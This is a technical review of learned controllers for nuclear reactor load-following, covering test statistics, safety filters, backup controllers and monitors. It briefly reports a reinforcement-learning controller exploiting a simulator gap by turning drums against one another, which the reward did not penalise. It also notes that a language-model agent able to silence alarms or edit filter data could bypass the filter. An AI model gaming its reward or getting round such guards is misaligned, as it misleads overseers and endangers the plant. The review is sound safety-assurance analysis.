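Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, trained a small language model with 360 million parameters to choose control rod movements. The model receives the current and desired power as text and outputs six numbers, which give the final position, start time and speed for each of two groups of rods, called banks. It does not converse or explain its choices.

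The training examples came from KOMODO, an open-source simulator of pressurised water reactors. The team first trained the model on rod commands alone, to teach it what a valid command looks like, and then added the power levels. They tested each version of the model on 2,000 new cases. Without the first stage, only 0.3% of the model's commands brought power within 5% of the target. With both stages, the results depended heavily on the amount of training data.

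| Training examples | Final power within 1% of target | Within 5% | Within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.0% | 36.9% | 61.5% |
| 10,000 | 26.2% | 83.9% | 96.0% |
| 100,000 | 92.0% | 97.4% | 100% |

The version with the most data missed the 5% band 53 times. Nearly all of these failures came from moving both banks at once, which worked in only 23 of 75 attempts. All the failures occurred when the requested change was less than 10%, where the success rate was 86%. That is a weak result, because leaving the rods alone would have counted as a success for a requested change of 4%. Lee and colleagues say in one passage that the worst error was under 2%, but this cannot be right if 53 runs were off by more than 5%. Elsewhere they report that 1% of runs had errors above about 7.2%.

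The language model's 97.4% success rate and the 97.8% of the best Framatome network measure different things. The language model gives one command at the start, the simulator carries it out, and the team checks only the power at the end. A run would still count as a success even if power overshot on the way or the axial offset left its band. The model also gets no feedback on how the reactor responds, so it cannot correct a mistake.

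The comparison with conventional control has the same weakness. Lee and colleagues report success rates of 40.7% and 75.8% for two simpler methods that they label PID. PID controllers, the standard industrial type, normally keep measuring and correcting the error, but these two methods calculated a single rod movement in advance because the simulator allowed no feedback during a run. The team says the comparison does not show an advantage over modern conventional control.

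In the main tests, the rods always started from the same positions, and no error exceeded 10%. The team later trained a version of the controller on those positions and a second set, and some of its errors exceeded 10%. From the original positions, it came within 5% of the target in 99.6% of cases, with a worst error of 10.5%. From the new positions, it did so in 90.3% of cases, with a worst error of 21.2%.

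Lee and colleagues claim that their model is reliable on cases like those in training, but they do not claim that it would be safe in a real plant. They note that they did not test sensor faults or degraded equipment, and they suggest using the model to propose commands that an operator or another program would check.

### Controllers that learn by trial and error

Reinforcement learning needs a fast simulator, because a program may take more than a million steps to learn a useful strategy. Many researchers therefore use point kinetics, a fast model that treats the whole core as a single point with one power level. It tracks total power well but doesn't represent how power is distributed within the core.

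Tunkle, Abdulraheem and colleagues (2025), in *Nuclear Microreactor Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller on such a model of the Holos-Quad, a 22-megawatt gas-cooled design that fits in a shipping container. Eight rotating drums, each with a neutron absorber on one side, control the reactor's power. Each second, the controller earned two points minus the power error in percent. It trained on a single 200-second pattern in which power fell from 100% to 55%, then rose to 80%.

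The team then compared one learned controller, which moved all the drums together, with a PID controller.

| Test | Average error, learned controller | Average error, PID |
|---|---|---|
| Steeper power changes, 200 seconds | 0.15% | 0.37% |
| Power down to 30%, 200 seconds | 0.23% | 0.60% |
| Mixed changes over about 5.5 hours | 0.26% | 0.006% |

The second test reached power levels well below any in the training pattern, so the result is encouraging. The third test gave xenon time to build up, and the learned controller let a small error persist that the PID controller removed. Tunkle and colleagues attribute this to training that never included xenon's slow effects, and they consider an error below 1% acceptable.

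Another version controlled the eight drums separately and had an even lower error of 0.13% in the first test, partly because it turned some drums against others, using more than twice as much drum movement. In a real core, that would distort the power distribution, but the simulator could not represent the distortion, so the program lost no points for it. In the long test, drums reached the ends of their travel and the average error rose to 2.2%. Eight copies of one program, each controlling its own drum, worked better. This kept the drums in step, though the error in the first test was 0.39%, slightly worse than PID.

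Other researchers give the learned program a smaller role. Rigby, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Augment Conventional PID Control*, supplement an existing PID controller with a learned signal designed to improve control of the steam generator's outlet temperature when power changes by 9 to 15% per minute.

Ibrahim and Lim (2025), in *A Deterministic Assurance Framework for Licensable Explainable AI Grid-Interactive Nuclear Control*, tested a learned controller that moves the valve admitting steam to the turbine. They set pass marks in advance, including no time outside the safety limits, and ran each test scenario once from fixed conditions. The learned controller passed every test, while well-tuned PID and fuzzy-logic controllers each failed some of the severe ones. Outsiders can easily repeat these tests because the conditions and pass marks are fixed,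 but a pass applies only to the exact scenarios tested.

The bigger problem is the plant model, which Ibrahim and Lim call high-fidelity. They set the fuel and coolant temperature feedbacks to zero, and the rods contribute nothing either. With those settings, their equations keep the reactor's power constant whatever the turbine valve does. The tests may provide some evidence of how well the program controls a turbine, but almost none about the reactor.

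In *PINN-Based Digital Twin and Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous SMR Load-Following Control*, Park enforces limits more directly. The 24-variable model represents a small reactor similar to the American NuScale design. During training, the penalty for breaking a limit grows as long as violations continue, and a safety filter then checks each command. Park set three limits: a departure from nucleate boiling ratio (DNBR) of at least 1.3, a cladding temperature of at most 344 °C, and a power change of at most 5% per minute. Park also followed good practice by testing the controller on a plant whose properties differed by 5 to 15% from those in its model.

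Park reports no safety violations, but the only evidence given is that the DNBR never fell below 2.15. When demand changed suddenly by 20% of full power, the combined controller's largest tracking error was 40.4%, compared with 16.2% for PID. Park describes this as an overshoot that the filter deliberately allowed. If the error is in percent of full power, the reactor's power must have changed by about 60 percentage points in the 700 seconds between changes in demand. The controller's limit of 5% per minute would have allowed only 58, so the controller appears to have exceeded it.

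| | Simulator | How it handles limits | Reported violations | Tests outside the training conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tunkle and colleagues | Point model of a microreactor | Caps drum speed; ends a run above 110% power | Temperatures stayed within limits | Lower power, longer runs, noise, a stuck drum |
| Ibrahim and Lim | Point model with no temperature feedback | Caps valve speed; ends a run when it crosses a limit | None, with one run per scenario | Noise, changing plant properties and successive load changes, some possibly also used in training |
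| Park | 24-variable model of a small reactor | Growing penalties and a safety filter | None claimed, but no figures for two of the three limits | Altered plant properties and noise |

The simulators and limits differ too much to rank the controllers from these results. Unlike the Framatome study, none of the three studies reports a count of constraint violations over a large random sample.

### What simulation cannot show

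A learned controller is usually trained and tested on the same simulator, so an error in the simulator may not lower its score, as the opposing drums show. The Framatome optimiser's perfect record also calls for some caution, because the optimiser apparently plans with the same equations that simulate the plant. In a real reactor, its predictions would sometimes be wrong. Altering the plant's properties, as Park did, reveals some of a controller's sensitivity to model errors, but it cannot reveal the effect of physics that the model leaves out.

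A more detailed simulator would help, but Tunkle and colleagues think even a two-dimensional simulation of the core could be too slow for training. They expect to keep training on simple models and then check the result on detailed ones. In the University of Michigan's *Reinforcement learning for nuclear microreactor control* (2025), Majdi Radaideh, one of the researchers, names high-fidelity simulation as the next step. Researchers would still need measurements from a particular plant to find out how well the detailed simulator matches it.

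A simulation includes only the faults its designers add. Tunkle's team fixed one control drum in place, and the others compensated. In a real core, the drums near the stuck one would need to move further than the distant ones, which a point model cannot show. Ibrahim and Lim's "cascading-fault" scenario contains only successive load changes, with no equipment failures. Several studies add random noise to the measurements, but noise tends to average out, while a drifting sensor keeps biasing the controller in one direction. A simulation that assumes perfect sensors would count a run as feasible even if, in the plant, a drifting sensor would have hidden a breach of the axial offset limit.

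A test set can miss rare events even when the simulator can represent them. The 1,000 Framatome test runs add up to about five and a half years of operation, so a combination of xenon and demand that occurs once in 20 years would have only about a one in four chance of appearing in them. Running 20,000 tests would almost certainly include it. But the test generator varies only the xenon conditions and the power profile of a single plant, so no number of runs would include a stuck dilution valve or a core with a new type of fuel.

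## How many failure-free tests a reliability claim needs

Three of the four Framatome networks completed 1,000 simulated runs without breaking a limit when they only supplied the optimiser's starting guess. The number of clean runs bounds how high the failure probability could plausibly be, but it doesn't show that the probability is zero. A controller that fails once in 10,000 runs would pass the same test nine times out of ten.

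### The zero-failure formula

Suppose a controller fails in each run with probability p. It gets through n independent runs without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with confidence C that the true failure probability is below p, a tester needs enough runs that a controller as bad as p would pass with a probability of at most 1 − C:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C, so n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p).

For p = 5% and C = 95%, the formula gives 58.4, so the tester needs 59 clean runs.

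| Failure probability to rule out | Clean tests for 95% confidence | Clean tests for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

When p is small, the 95% column is close to 3/p, so a claim ten times stronger needs about ten times as many tests. Allowing one failure also increases the number of tests needed, to 93 for the 5% claim.

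The 95% confidence level means that a controller worse than claimed will pass the test at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that a controller that passes has a 95% probability of meeting the claim, because that probability also depends on how likely the controller was to meet the claim before the test.

### Wilks's formula and 95/95 margins

Accident analysts use the same number, 59, to calculate safety margins. Suppose they want a temperature that the cladding will stay below in 95% of cases. They run the accident code 59 times, each time drawing the uncertain inputs at random. Each run has a 5% chance of exceeding the true 95% value, so the probability that all 59 stay below it is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. The highest of the 59 results is therefore at or above the true value with at least 95% confidence, which makes it a 95/95 value. Engineers call this Wilks's formula, after the statistician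 Samuel Wilks. It works for any number of uncertain inputs and any shape of distribution, which made it attractive when each run of an accident code was slow. Westinghouse also aims for 95/95 in its setpoint calculations, but does so by combining separate error terms.

Another set of 59 runs would give a somewhat different highest temperature, and the 95/95 guarantee would not hold if an analyst tried several sets and kept the most favourable. With 93 runs, the second-highest temperature is also a 95/95 value, and it varies less from one set to the next.

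Developers could use the same method for a learned controller by recording the largest axial offset deviation in each run. With 95% confidence, at least 99.7% of runs would stay at or below the highest deviation recorded in 1,000 runs. If that deviation were 4.6 points against a limit of 5, developers could claim a margin of 0.4 points. They could not make that claim if they recorded only whether each run broke the limit.

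### What 1,000 clean runs are worth

After 1,000 failure-free runs, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most about 0.3% per run. For 48-hour runs, that is about six failures per 100,000 hours, or 0.55 per year of continuous load-following. The tests therefore cannot rule out a controller that breaks a limit about once every 22 months.

ONR guidance says ordinary control equipment should typically be credited with no better than 0.1 failures a year. To support that figure at 95% confidence, a developer would need 30 years of failure-free operation, or about 5,500 runs. The comparison is rough, because slightly exceeding the axial offset limit is much less serious than the failures a regulator worries about most.

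Protection systems, which act on demand, must meet stricter reliability figures. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023) treats one failure in 10,000 demands as the best anyone can justifiably claim for a single computer-based safety system. At Sizewell B, the two protection systems together had to fail no more than once in ten million demands. A 1990s report by STUK, the Finnish regulator, quotes a national requirement of less than one failure in 100,000 demands for shutting down the reactor.

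| Function | Figure | Clean evidence for 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary control equipment | 0.1 failures a year | 30 years | 46 years |
| Single computer-based safety system | 1 in 10,000 demands | 30,000 tests | 46,000 tests |
| Reactor shutdown, Finland | 1 in 100,000 demands | 300,000 tests | 460,000 tests |
| Both protection systems, Sizewell B | 1 in 10 million demands | 30 million tests | 46 million tests |

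ONR expects high confidence, such as 99%, when a safety case relies on statistical testing. For a best estimate in a plant's overall risk model, 50% confidence may be enough, which reduces the number of tests needed from 46,000 to about 7,000. American and Korean laboratories have jointly used statistical testing on a real digital control system for an experimental loop at Idaho's Advanced Test Reactor. According to the NRC, the aim was to estimate the system's probability of failure on demand in a form that risk models could use.

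For control systems, ONR also accepts weaker evidence. If a complex system runs for two years of commissioning without a failure, its owner may assume 0.5 failures a year. The zero-failure formula gives only 63% confidence in that rate; at 95% confidence, the rate would be 1.5 a year. ONR tolerates this because operating experience would soon expose a rate that was much too low, and because with such a modest claim the plant must rely mainly on other systems for safety.

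### What the count assumes

The tests must follow the operating profile, the mix of conditions the controller will meet in service. Suppose a controller fails in 2% of runs with an abrupt change in demand and never fails otherwise. If such changes occur in 1% of the test runs, the controller has an 82% chance of passing all 1,000. If they occur in 20% of runs in service, it will fail in 0.4% of all service runs, more than the supposed bound of 0.3%.

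Even with the right profile, the bound applies only to the average failure rate across all conditions. If only 20 of the 1,000 runs included an abrupt change, those 20 cannot rule out a failure rate of 13% in such conditions. ONR warns against a similar mistake with control systems that perform many actions. If a system with 100 actions fails once a year, an analyst can't assume that each action fails once a century, because one action may cause all the failures.

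The runs must also be independent. A team that makes 1,000 runs by adding different noise to 50 demand profiles has something closer to 50 tests, which support a bound of only 5.8%. ONR also wants each test to start with the system in an identical state. This is easy to arrange for a network with no memory, but a reactor carries xenon over from one day to the next, so the starting conditions should come from realistic sequences of days. ONR says statistical testing applies only to systems that act on demand. The developer of a load-following controller, which works continuously, would have to persuade the regulator to treat each 48-hour run as one demand.

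A person or program must also judge each run correctly. If the judge misses half the failures, the true bound doubles to 0.6%. A program can easily compare a simulated axial offset with a limit, but it may be checking the wrong thing. For example, the tests of the rod-moving language model checked only the final power.

### Why retraining restarts the count

The formula applies to one unchanged program. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, which could make the program less reliable by any amount. Retraining can alter the whole network, so failure-free tests run before it are evidence about a different controller.

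Starting again takes little time in simulation, where 1,000 runs of a network on its own take less than six hours. But each attempt needs new runs, because if developers keep retraining a network until it passes the same 1,000, those runs have become part of its training.

Testing every version on new runs does not fully solve the problem if the team keeps only the version that passes. Suppose it trains 20 networks that each fail in 0.3% of runs. Each has about a 5% chance of completing 1,000 runs without a failure, so there is a 64% chance that at least one will. The team should choose a network first and then test it once, on runs not used to choose it.

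On a real reactor, 1,000 runs would take five and a half years, and each retraining would reset the count to zero. A controller that keeps learning in service would never accumulate any runs. ReachECO's repairs are a partial exception because they change the controller's action only in listed cells. A simulated run that never entered those cells would go exactly as before, so the developer needs to repeat only the runs that did enter them.

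### The case against relying on tests

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its average time to failure would be about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers could expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

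The two NASA researchers also reject two ways around this. One is to model how a program's reliability improves as programmers fix its faults, then extrapolate. For one program, the model implied that programmers would have to remove 23 faults, and that finding the last would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini report similar diminishing returns in tests of a command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

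Another approach is to have separate teams write several versions of the program, which then vote on the output. But in an experiment with 27 versions and a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Networks trained on the same simulator would probably share even more errors.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for slow systems that testers can run much faster than real time. A load-following controller qualifies because a computer can simulate 48 hours of its operation in 20 seconds. Testing it to the one-in-a-billion standard at 95% confidence would take about 620 million runs, or five months on 1,000 computers.

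That calculation assumes a perfect simulator. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible, but say that the main doubt is then about the test equipment and the method of judging whether a test failed. If there is a 1% chance that the simulator omits something that would make the controller fail, more runs on that simulator will not reduce that chance. They also deny having set a universal limit, such as one in 10,000, because what a developer can show depends on the system and the available evidence.

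Nuclear regulators have drawn a similar conclusion. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software's *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026) treats it as widely accepted that a safety assessment can't consist only of verifying and testing the finished product. The task force, which includes regulators and technical organisations from nine countries, says its positions still apply to machine learning.

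### Giving credit for earlier evidence

The zero-failure formula ignores everything known about a controller before the tests. A Bayesian assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what earlier evidence suggests about the failure rate, and updates it with the test results. In Littlewood and Strigini's version, two numbers, a and b, describe the prior. After a time t₀ without failure, the probability of surviving a further time t is

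R(t) = ((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))ᵃ.

When a = 1, b has the same effect as extra hours of failure-free testing. An assessor who starts with almost no knowledge of the system's reliability sets b to zero. After t₀ hours of testing without a failure, the chance of another t₀ hours without one is then one half. On the same basis, 1,000 failure-free runs give only a 50% chance that the next 1,000 will also be failure-free.

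Suppose the developers can test a system for 1,000 hours but want a 50% chance that it will run for another million without failing. They need b = 999,000, so nearly all their confidence has to come from the prior. Littlewood and Strigini doubt that a good development process can justify such a strong prior. Even if a process has succeeded ten times out of ten, an assessor who started from ignorance would give the next product only an 11 in 12 chance of success.

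A mathematical proof could justify a stronger reliability claim. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a proof is sound, and thinks the controller would fail in 1% of runs if it isn't. After 1,000 clean runs, the 10% doubt shrinks to about five in a million. But if a faulty controller would fail in only one run in 10,000, the doubt shrinks only to 9%, because even a faulty controller would probably pass all 1,000 runs.

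When conditions change, earlier evidence is useful only to the extent that the old conditions resemble the new ones. Littlewood and Strigini note that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software, so an assessor who uses evidence from one reactor to support a claim about another is relying on judgement.

### Testing rare events more often

Importance sampling tests rare conditions more often than they occur in service and corrects for this afterwards. The tester weights each failure by the ratio of the condition's frequency in service to its frequency in the tests. If a severe drop in demand occurs in one run in 1,000 in service but in half the test runs, each failure in those test runs counts as 1/500 of a failure.

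If the controller passes 1,000 runs with a severe drop, its failure rate in that condition is below 0.3% at 95% confidence. Severe drops occur in 0.1% of runs, so at the same confidence they contribute at most three failures per million runs overall. Ordinary random testing would need about a million runs to include as many severe drops. The other 99.9% of runs need separate evidence.

This method requires the tester to know which conditions are dangerous and how often they occur. If the grid changes and severe drops become ten times as common, the tester can recalculate the bound without running new tests. But if the danger lies in a combination of xenon and demand that nobody thought to test more often, the method doesn't help and may even divert test runs away from that combination.

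### Conformal prediction

Ma and colleagues set the error bounds on their learned plant model with conformal prediction, which needs fewer measurements than Wilks's formula. The largest of 19 past errors can serve as a 95% bound, because the next error has a one in 20 chance of exceeding it. Wilks's formula needs 59 measurements because it also accounts for the chance of an unlucky sample.

The method assumes that errors are exchangeable, meaning that past and future errors could swap places without changing the statistics. Successive errors within a run are usually related, so Ma and colleagues give each run a single score, its largest weighted error, and compare whole runs. Retraining the controller can break the assumption even if the plant stays the same, because the new controller may take the plant into states where the model is less accurate.

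After such a change, the old bound has no guarantee behind it until the engineer collects new errors. Nineteen 48-hour runs would take 38 days on a real plant, which is manageable after refuelling, although consecutive runs would not be fully independent. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), a report for the ONR, says that it may be very difficult to estimate how likely a system is to fail on inputs unlike its training data, and that this likelihood may change with further training. It recommends more research into the limits of testing AI systems and into other ways of assuring their safety.

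## How a simpler protective layer can carry the safety claim

A developer who cannot prove enough about a learned controller or test it for long enough can base the safety claim on a simpler protective layer. In this design, the learned controller only proposes actions. A safety filter checks each proposal, a conventional backup controller takes over if the filter cannot find a safe action, and the protection system can still shut the reactor down if both fail. If the filter and the backup can handle any proposal, the developer does not have to show that the learned controller makes good ones.

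### One control cycle

Suppose a program decides every ten minutes how much boric acid or water to add to the coolant. One cycle might run as follows:

1. Instruments measure power, temperatures, rod position and boron concentration, and a model estimates what they cannot measure, such as the xenon in each part of the core.
2. A monitor checks that these values lie in the range for which engineers tested the learned controller. If they do not, the backup controller acts in this cycle.
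3. The learned controller proposes an action.
4. The filter calculates the worst result the action could have. It passes a safe proposal unchanged and replaces an unsafe one with the nearest safe action.
5. If the filter finds no safe action, or runs out of time, the backup controller acts.
6. The pumps carry out the command.

The protection system operates outside this sequence and keeps comparing its own readings with the trip setpoints, regardless of what the other programs have calculated.

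### The smallest safe change

The toy power controller shows what happens in step 4. The deviation from target power, x, becomes 0.9x + u + w one step later, where the disturbance w lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and the limit is |x| ≤ 5. Take B(x) = |x| − 5 as the barrier function, which is negative inside the limit. When the learned controller proposes u, the filter applies the action v that solves

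minimise (v − u)²

subject to B(0.9x + v + w) ≤ (1 − γ)B(x) for every possible w.

The number γ is the largest share of the remaining margin that one step may use. Suppose x = 4 and the learned controller proposes u = +2, which would push the power further from its target.

| Rule | Worst case at x = 4 | Action applied |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 3.6 + 2 + 0.5 = 6.1, over the limit | +2 |
| Stay within the limit (γ = 1) | 3.6 + v + 0.5 ≤ 5 | +0.9 |
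| Use at most half the margin (γ = ½) | 3.6 + v + 0.5 ≤ 4.5 | +0.4 |
| Stay within the limit with a sensor error of ±0.3 | 3.87 + v + 0.5 ≤ 5 | +0.63 |

In the last row, the true deviation could be 4.3 when the instrument reads 4, so the filter has to start from 0.9 × 4.3 = 3.87.

In this plant, the filter always has a safe action available. Even at x = 5, doing nothing leaves the power at no more than 4.5 + 0.5 = 5. The power therefore stays within its limit whatever the learned controller proposes, and this one-line proof does not involve a neural network.

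Real plants are harder to protect because their controls have limited strength. According to *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the main challenge is finding a barrier function for which a safe action always remains, and using it is the easy part. Suppose the coefficient in the toy plant is 1.35, so that deviations grow by themselves, and the largest possible correction is 2. At x = 4.5, a full correction gives a worst case of 4.575, which is within the limit of 5 but further out. After three more worst-case steps the deviation is just under 5, and the next step takes it past 5.2, even with full correction every time. The barrier has to be at about 4.29, where a full correction just cancels the growth and the disturbance. A filter that enforced the limit of 5 one step at a time would let the plant drift beyond 4.29, after which even full corrections could not guarantee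 that it stayed within the limit.

### Handing over to a backup

Some designs switch controllers instead of applying a correction, an approach called the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) explains that it was originally meant to let engineers test complicated new controllers on safety-critical systems and update control software while it was running. At each moment, a monitor selects either the complicated controller or a simple, trusted one. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the two controllers need not do the same job. A reactor's backup controller might hold the power steady and correct the axial offset while ignoring the grid operator's requests.

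The monitor has to hand control to the backup while the backup can still recover the plant. In the original toy plant, a monitor that measures only the power has to switch at a deviation of about 2.8, because the next command could be +2. A filter that checks each command can leave the learned controller in charge up to a deviation of 5.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) describe the general trade-off between filters and switching in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. Filters have to solve an optimisation problem while the plant runs, and they can make the commands fluctuate rapidly. Switching to a backup controller avoids that optimisation, but it limits the learned controller to the backup's certified region. The team's remedy, tried on path-following robots, is to keep several backup controllers and choose among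 them as conditions change.

### A filter and a backup in load-following

Beja-Battais, Grossetête and Vayatis (2026), in *Accelerating Nonlinear MPC by Behavior Cloning with Separated Timescales*, combined checking and switching in a test on simulated load-following. Before each command, a model simulates the network's plan for the next 30 minutes. If the axial offset stays within five points of its target at every step, the plant receives the network's command. Otherwise, the optimiser that the network imitates chooses the command. In the team's warm-start test, by contrast, the optimiser ran every time.

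The team trained 20 networks of each of four designs. It tested them on 500 ordinary 48-hour runs and on 175 runs in which power demand abruptly reversed, which never happened in training.

| | Ordinary runs | Runs with sudden reversals |
|---|---|---|
| Runs within the limit, network alone | 94–97% | 10–26% |
| Runs within the limit, with check and backup | 99.8–99.9% | 98.5–98.7% |
| Plans the check rejected | 1.6% | 3.1% |
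| Speed compared with the optimiser alone | 6.8 times | 4.8 times |

The results in the right-hand column are the better evidence for the design. In unfamiliar conditions, the networks alone were useless, but the combination kept nearly every run within the limit. It rejected only 3.1% of plans, which suggests that a few bad decisions ruined most of the runs that failed without the protective layer. More accurate networks had almost as many plans rejected as less accurate ones, so Beja-Battais and colleagues think a few intrinsically hard situations cause most rejections.

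The optimiser scored 100% in these tests only because the team had selected runs that it could complete. In a separate set of 500 runs, the demand was too aggressive even for the optimiser. The networks alone violated the limit by 20 to 44% more than the optimiser did, while the networks with the check violated it by about the same amount as the optimiser. A check of this kind cannot make an impossible demand safe, so a person or another system has to refuse the demand, as the American Part 53 rules require for load-following.

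The remaining failures on ordinary runs amount to one breach every three to five years of continuous load-following. That is a large improvement on one every month or two, but it is still more frequent than the one every ten years that British guidance typically allows for ordinary control equipment.

The most likely cause is the 30-minute horizon. A well-built predictive filter accepts a plan only if it ends in a set of states where a known controller can keep the plant safe indefinitely. The filter can then always fall back on the rest of that plan in the next cycle, so it never runs out of safe actions. Beja-Battais and colleagues could not calculate such a set for their 22-variable model. Because xenon acts over hours, a plan can look harmless for 30 minutes and still lead to a state from which no boron command can keep the offset in its band.

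### Safe use of an unsafe component

The argument for this kind of design is that a system can be safe even if the AI inside it is not. Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, apply this argument to two cases. In the first, which they compare to a nuclear plant, a control system and an independent safety function already exist. A developer adds the AI and a monitor, which decides in every cycle whether the AI or the old control logic will act. The safety function is unchanged, so the developer only has to show that the additions cannot interfere with it. An AI that behaves badly will trigger the safety function too often, but Winther and Fredriksen class this as a reliability problem, which requires less rigorous evidence.

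In the second case, no independent safety function exists, and the developer has to support three claims:

- The monitor notices that the plant is leaving its bounds and hands over before the plant becomes unsafe.
- The old control logic can avoid an unsafe state from wherever it takes over.
- Neither the AI nor the monitor can make the old control logic fail.

Whether a handover is feasible depends mainly on how fast the plant changes. Boron acts slowly enough to leave time for one, but a fast withdrawal of control rods might not leave enough.

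Reliability and safety are less separate than the first case suggests. Suppose a protection system fails once in 10,000 demands. If the control system causes one demand a year, the plant will go unprotected about once in 10,000 years. If a learned controller causes ten demands a year, that rises to about once in 1,000 years, even though the protection system is unchanged. The CNSC, ONR and NRC made much the same point with their turbine-maintenance example. A reviewer therefore still needs a defensible upper bound on how often the AI will cause a demand, but this bound can be far weaker than one for a safety system.

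Winther and Fredriksen also think the AI could keep learning during operation, since the argument treats it as a black box. That follows for the claims about the safety function but not for the rate of demands, because data on an earlier version of the AI is weak evidence about the current one.

Bye (2026), from the same Norwegian research institute, takes up their question in *AI and Operational Boundaries*. Bye's example is a learned controller that regulates the level of a tank in a chemical plant, where a standard PID controller would not work. Before using something similar in a nuclear plant, Bye would want to confine it to a few inputs and outputs so that engineers could test it thoroughly for one purpose. If it still failed, traditional back-up safety systems would deal with the consequences, so the safety claim could rest on them. Bye still concludes that AI should not enter the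 control loop without human oversight, and that nobody has settled what counts as confined or which hidden links could defeat the confinement.

That last worry is most serious for language-model agents. If an agent can only request setpoint changes, and every request goes through the filter, the filter works the same way whether or not the agent is a language model. But if the agent can also edit a procedure, silence an alarm or update the filter's data, it can affect the plant in ways the filter doesn't check.

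In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) consider efforts to make opaque AI trustworthy intrinsically difficult and think they offer little credible assurance. They would instead treat the AI as an untrusted black box with external guards. They concede that a guard may itself need AI when the task is perception, as in a self-driving car. This is less of a problem for reactors, because their controllers work with a few dozen numerical measurements that ordinary software can check.

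### The monitors in Adelard's study

Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study for the ONR, describes what such guards might consist of. It distinguishes three regions: the operational envelope, which is the set of conditions in which the system is supposed to work; the safe region, in which it remains safe; and the effective region, in which its supplier has shown that it does its job. The operational envelope should lie inside the other two, and monitors should intervene when the system leaves either of those two. Drawing these boundaries is difficult when there are many variables, and a neural network's effective region may have holes that no test has found.

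| Monitor | What it checks | Load-following example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Whether the inputs are in the expected range | Demand is reversing faster than in any test | Unusual combinations of normal values are hard to recognise |
| Health | Signs of uncertainty inside the AI | A tiny change in one reading changes the command a lot | The confidence value usually comes from the AI itself and is not a probability |
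| Behaviour | Whether the outputs respect fixed bounds | A dilution would push the axial offset out of its band | Tight bounds remove much of the AI's benefit |

Adelard advises against relying heavily on monitors that try to recognise unfamiliar inputs. The behaviour monitor is the strongest of the three because it can work without any knowledge of the AI. Adelard also describes a version that tests a planned sequence of actions on a simulation of the plant before anyone uses it. The Framatome check does essentially the same thing.

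Every monitor needs a recovery plan. Adelard expects that the plan will usually be to hand over to a person, because if conventional software could work out the right answer, the plant would use it instead of an AI. Load-following is an exception, since the optimiser is a conventional backup that does the same job. The developer therefore has to explain why the plant should not run the optimiser all the time.

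Adelard argues that if fixed bounds make every output safe, the system would be equally safe with a random number generator in place of the AI. The licensee can therefore use bounded outputs to help show that the risk is tolerable, but not that it is as low as reasonably practicable, as British law requires. For that, the licensee has to show that the AI is better than the conventional alternatives.

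### How a filter changes the controller behind it

Adding a filter to a finished controller may make the commands oscillate, a problem called chattering. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, explain that this can happen when a controller trained without the filter repeatedly issues commands that would cross a limit and the filter repeatedly overrides them. In their experiments with a small drone, in simulation and in flight, a controller trained with the filter flew more smoothly and followed its path better. It also learned from fewer trials, and the filter prevented violations during training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter* (2025) reports a similar pattern for a drifting car, where the filter corrected the controller heavily at first and much less as training went on.

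The filter can also hide information that the controller needs for learning. In the toy plant at x = 4, proposals of +1, +2 and +5 all become +0.9 and earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't show that +1 was nearly right. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025). The usual remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the size of the correction. If the penalty were the square of the correction, it would be 0.01, 1.21 and 16.81 for the three proposals, and the controller would learn to move towards the safe range.

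Markgraf and colleagues compared two ways of training with a filter on four tasks, including balancing a pendulum and managing a building's energy use. The first treats the filter as part of the plant, and the second builds it into the controller. The second method caused some training runs of one algorithm to fail on the harder tasks. With suitable penalties it usually did as well as the first or better, but it took 3 to 12 times as much computing time. Treating the filter as part of the plant is simpler and probably good enough for most developers.

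Training with a filter can weaken the safety case because, as Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues note, the controller may come to depend on the filter and perform badly without it. The plant's procedures should then treat a failed filter as a reason to switch off the learned controller as well. The Framatome networks did not train with the check, and adding it improved how closely they followed the target offset, because the optimiser that replaced the rejected plans was better at the task than the networks were.

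### Where the argument breaks down

The filter protects the plant only if it receives an accurate measurement of the plant's state. Suppose the toy plant's deviation is 4, but a faulty sensor reads 1. The filter calculates a worst case of 0.9 + 2 + 0.5 = 3.4 and approves the proposed +2, but the deviation may actually reach 6.1. Three copies of the filter would all make the same mistake if they used the same sensor. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) argues against plain duplication for this reason and recommends different algorithms or different kinds of sensor. Since control and protection often share sensors, a developer may have to install separate instruments, or at least cross-check the existing ones, before calling the filter independent.

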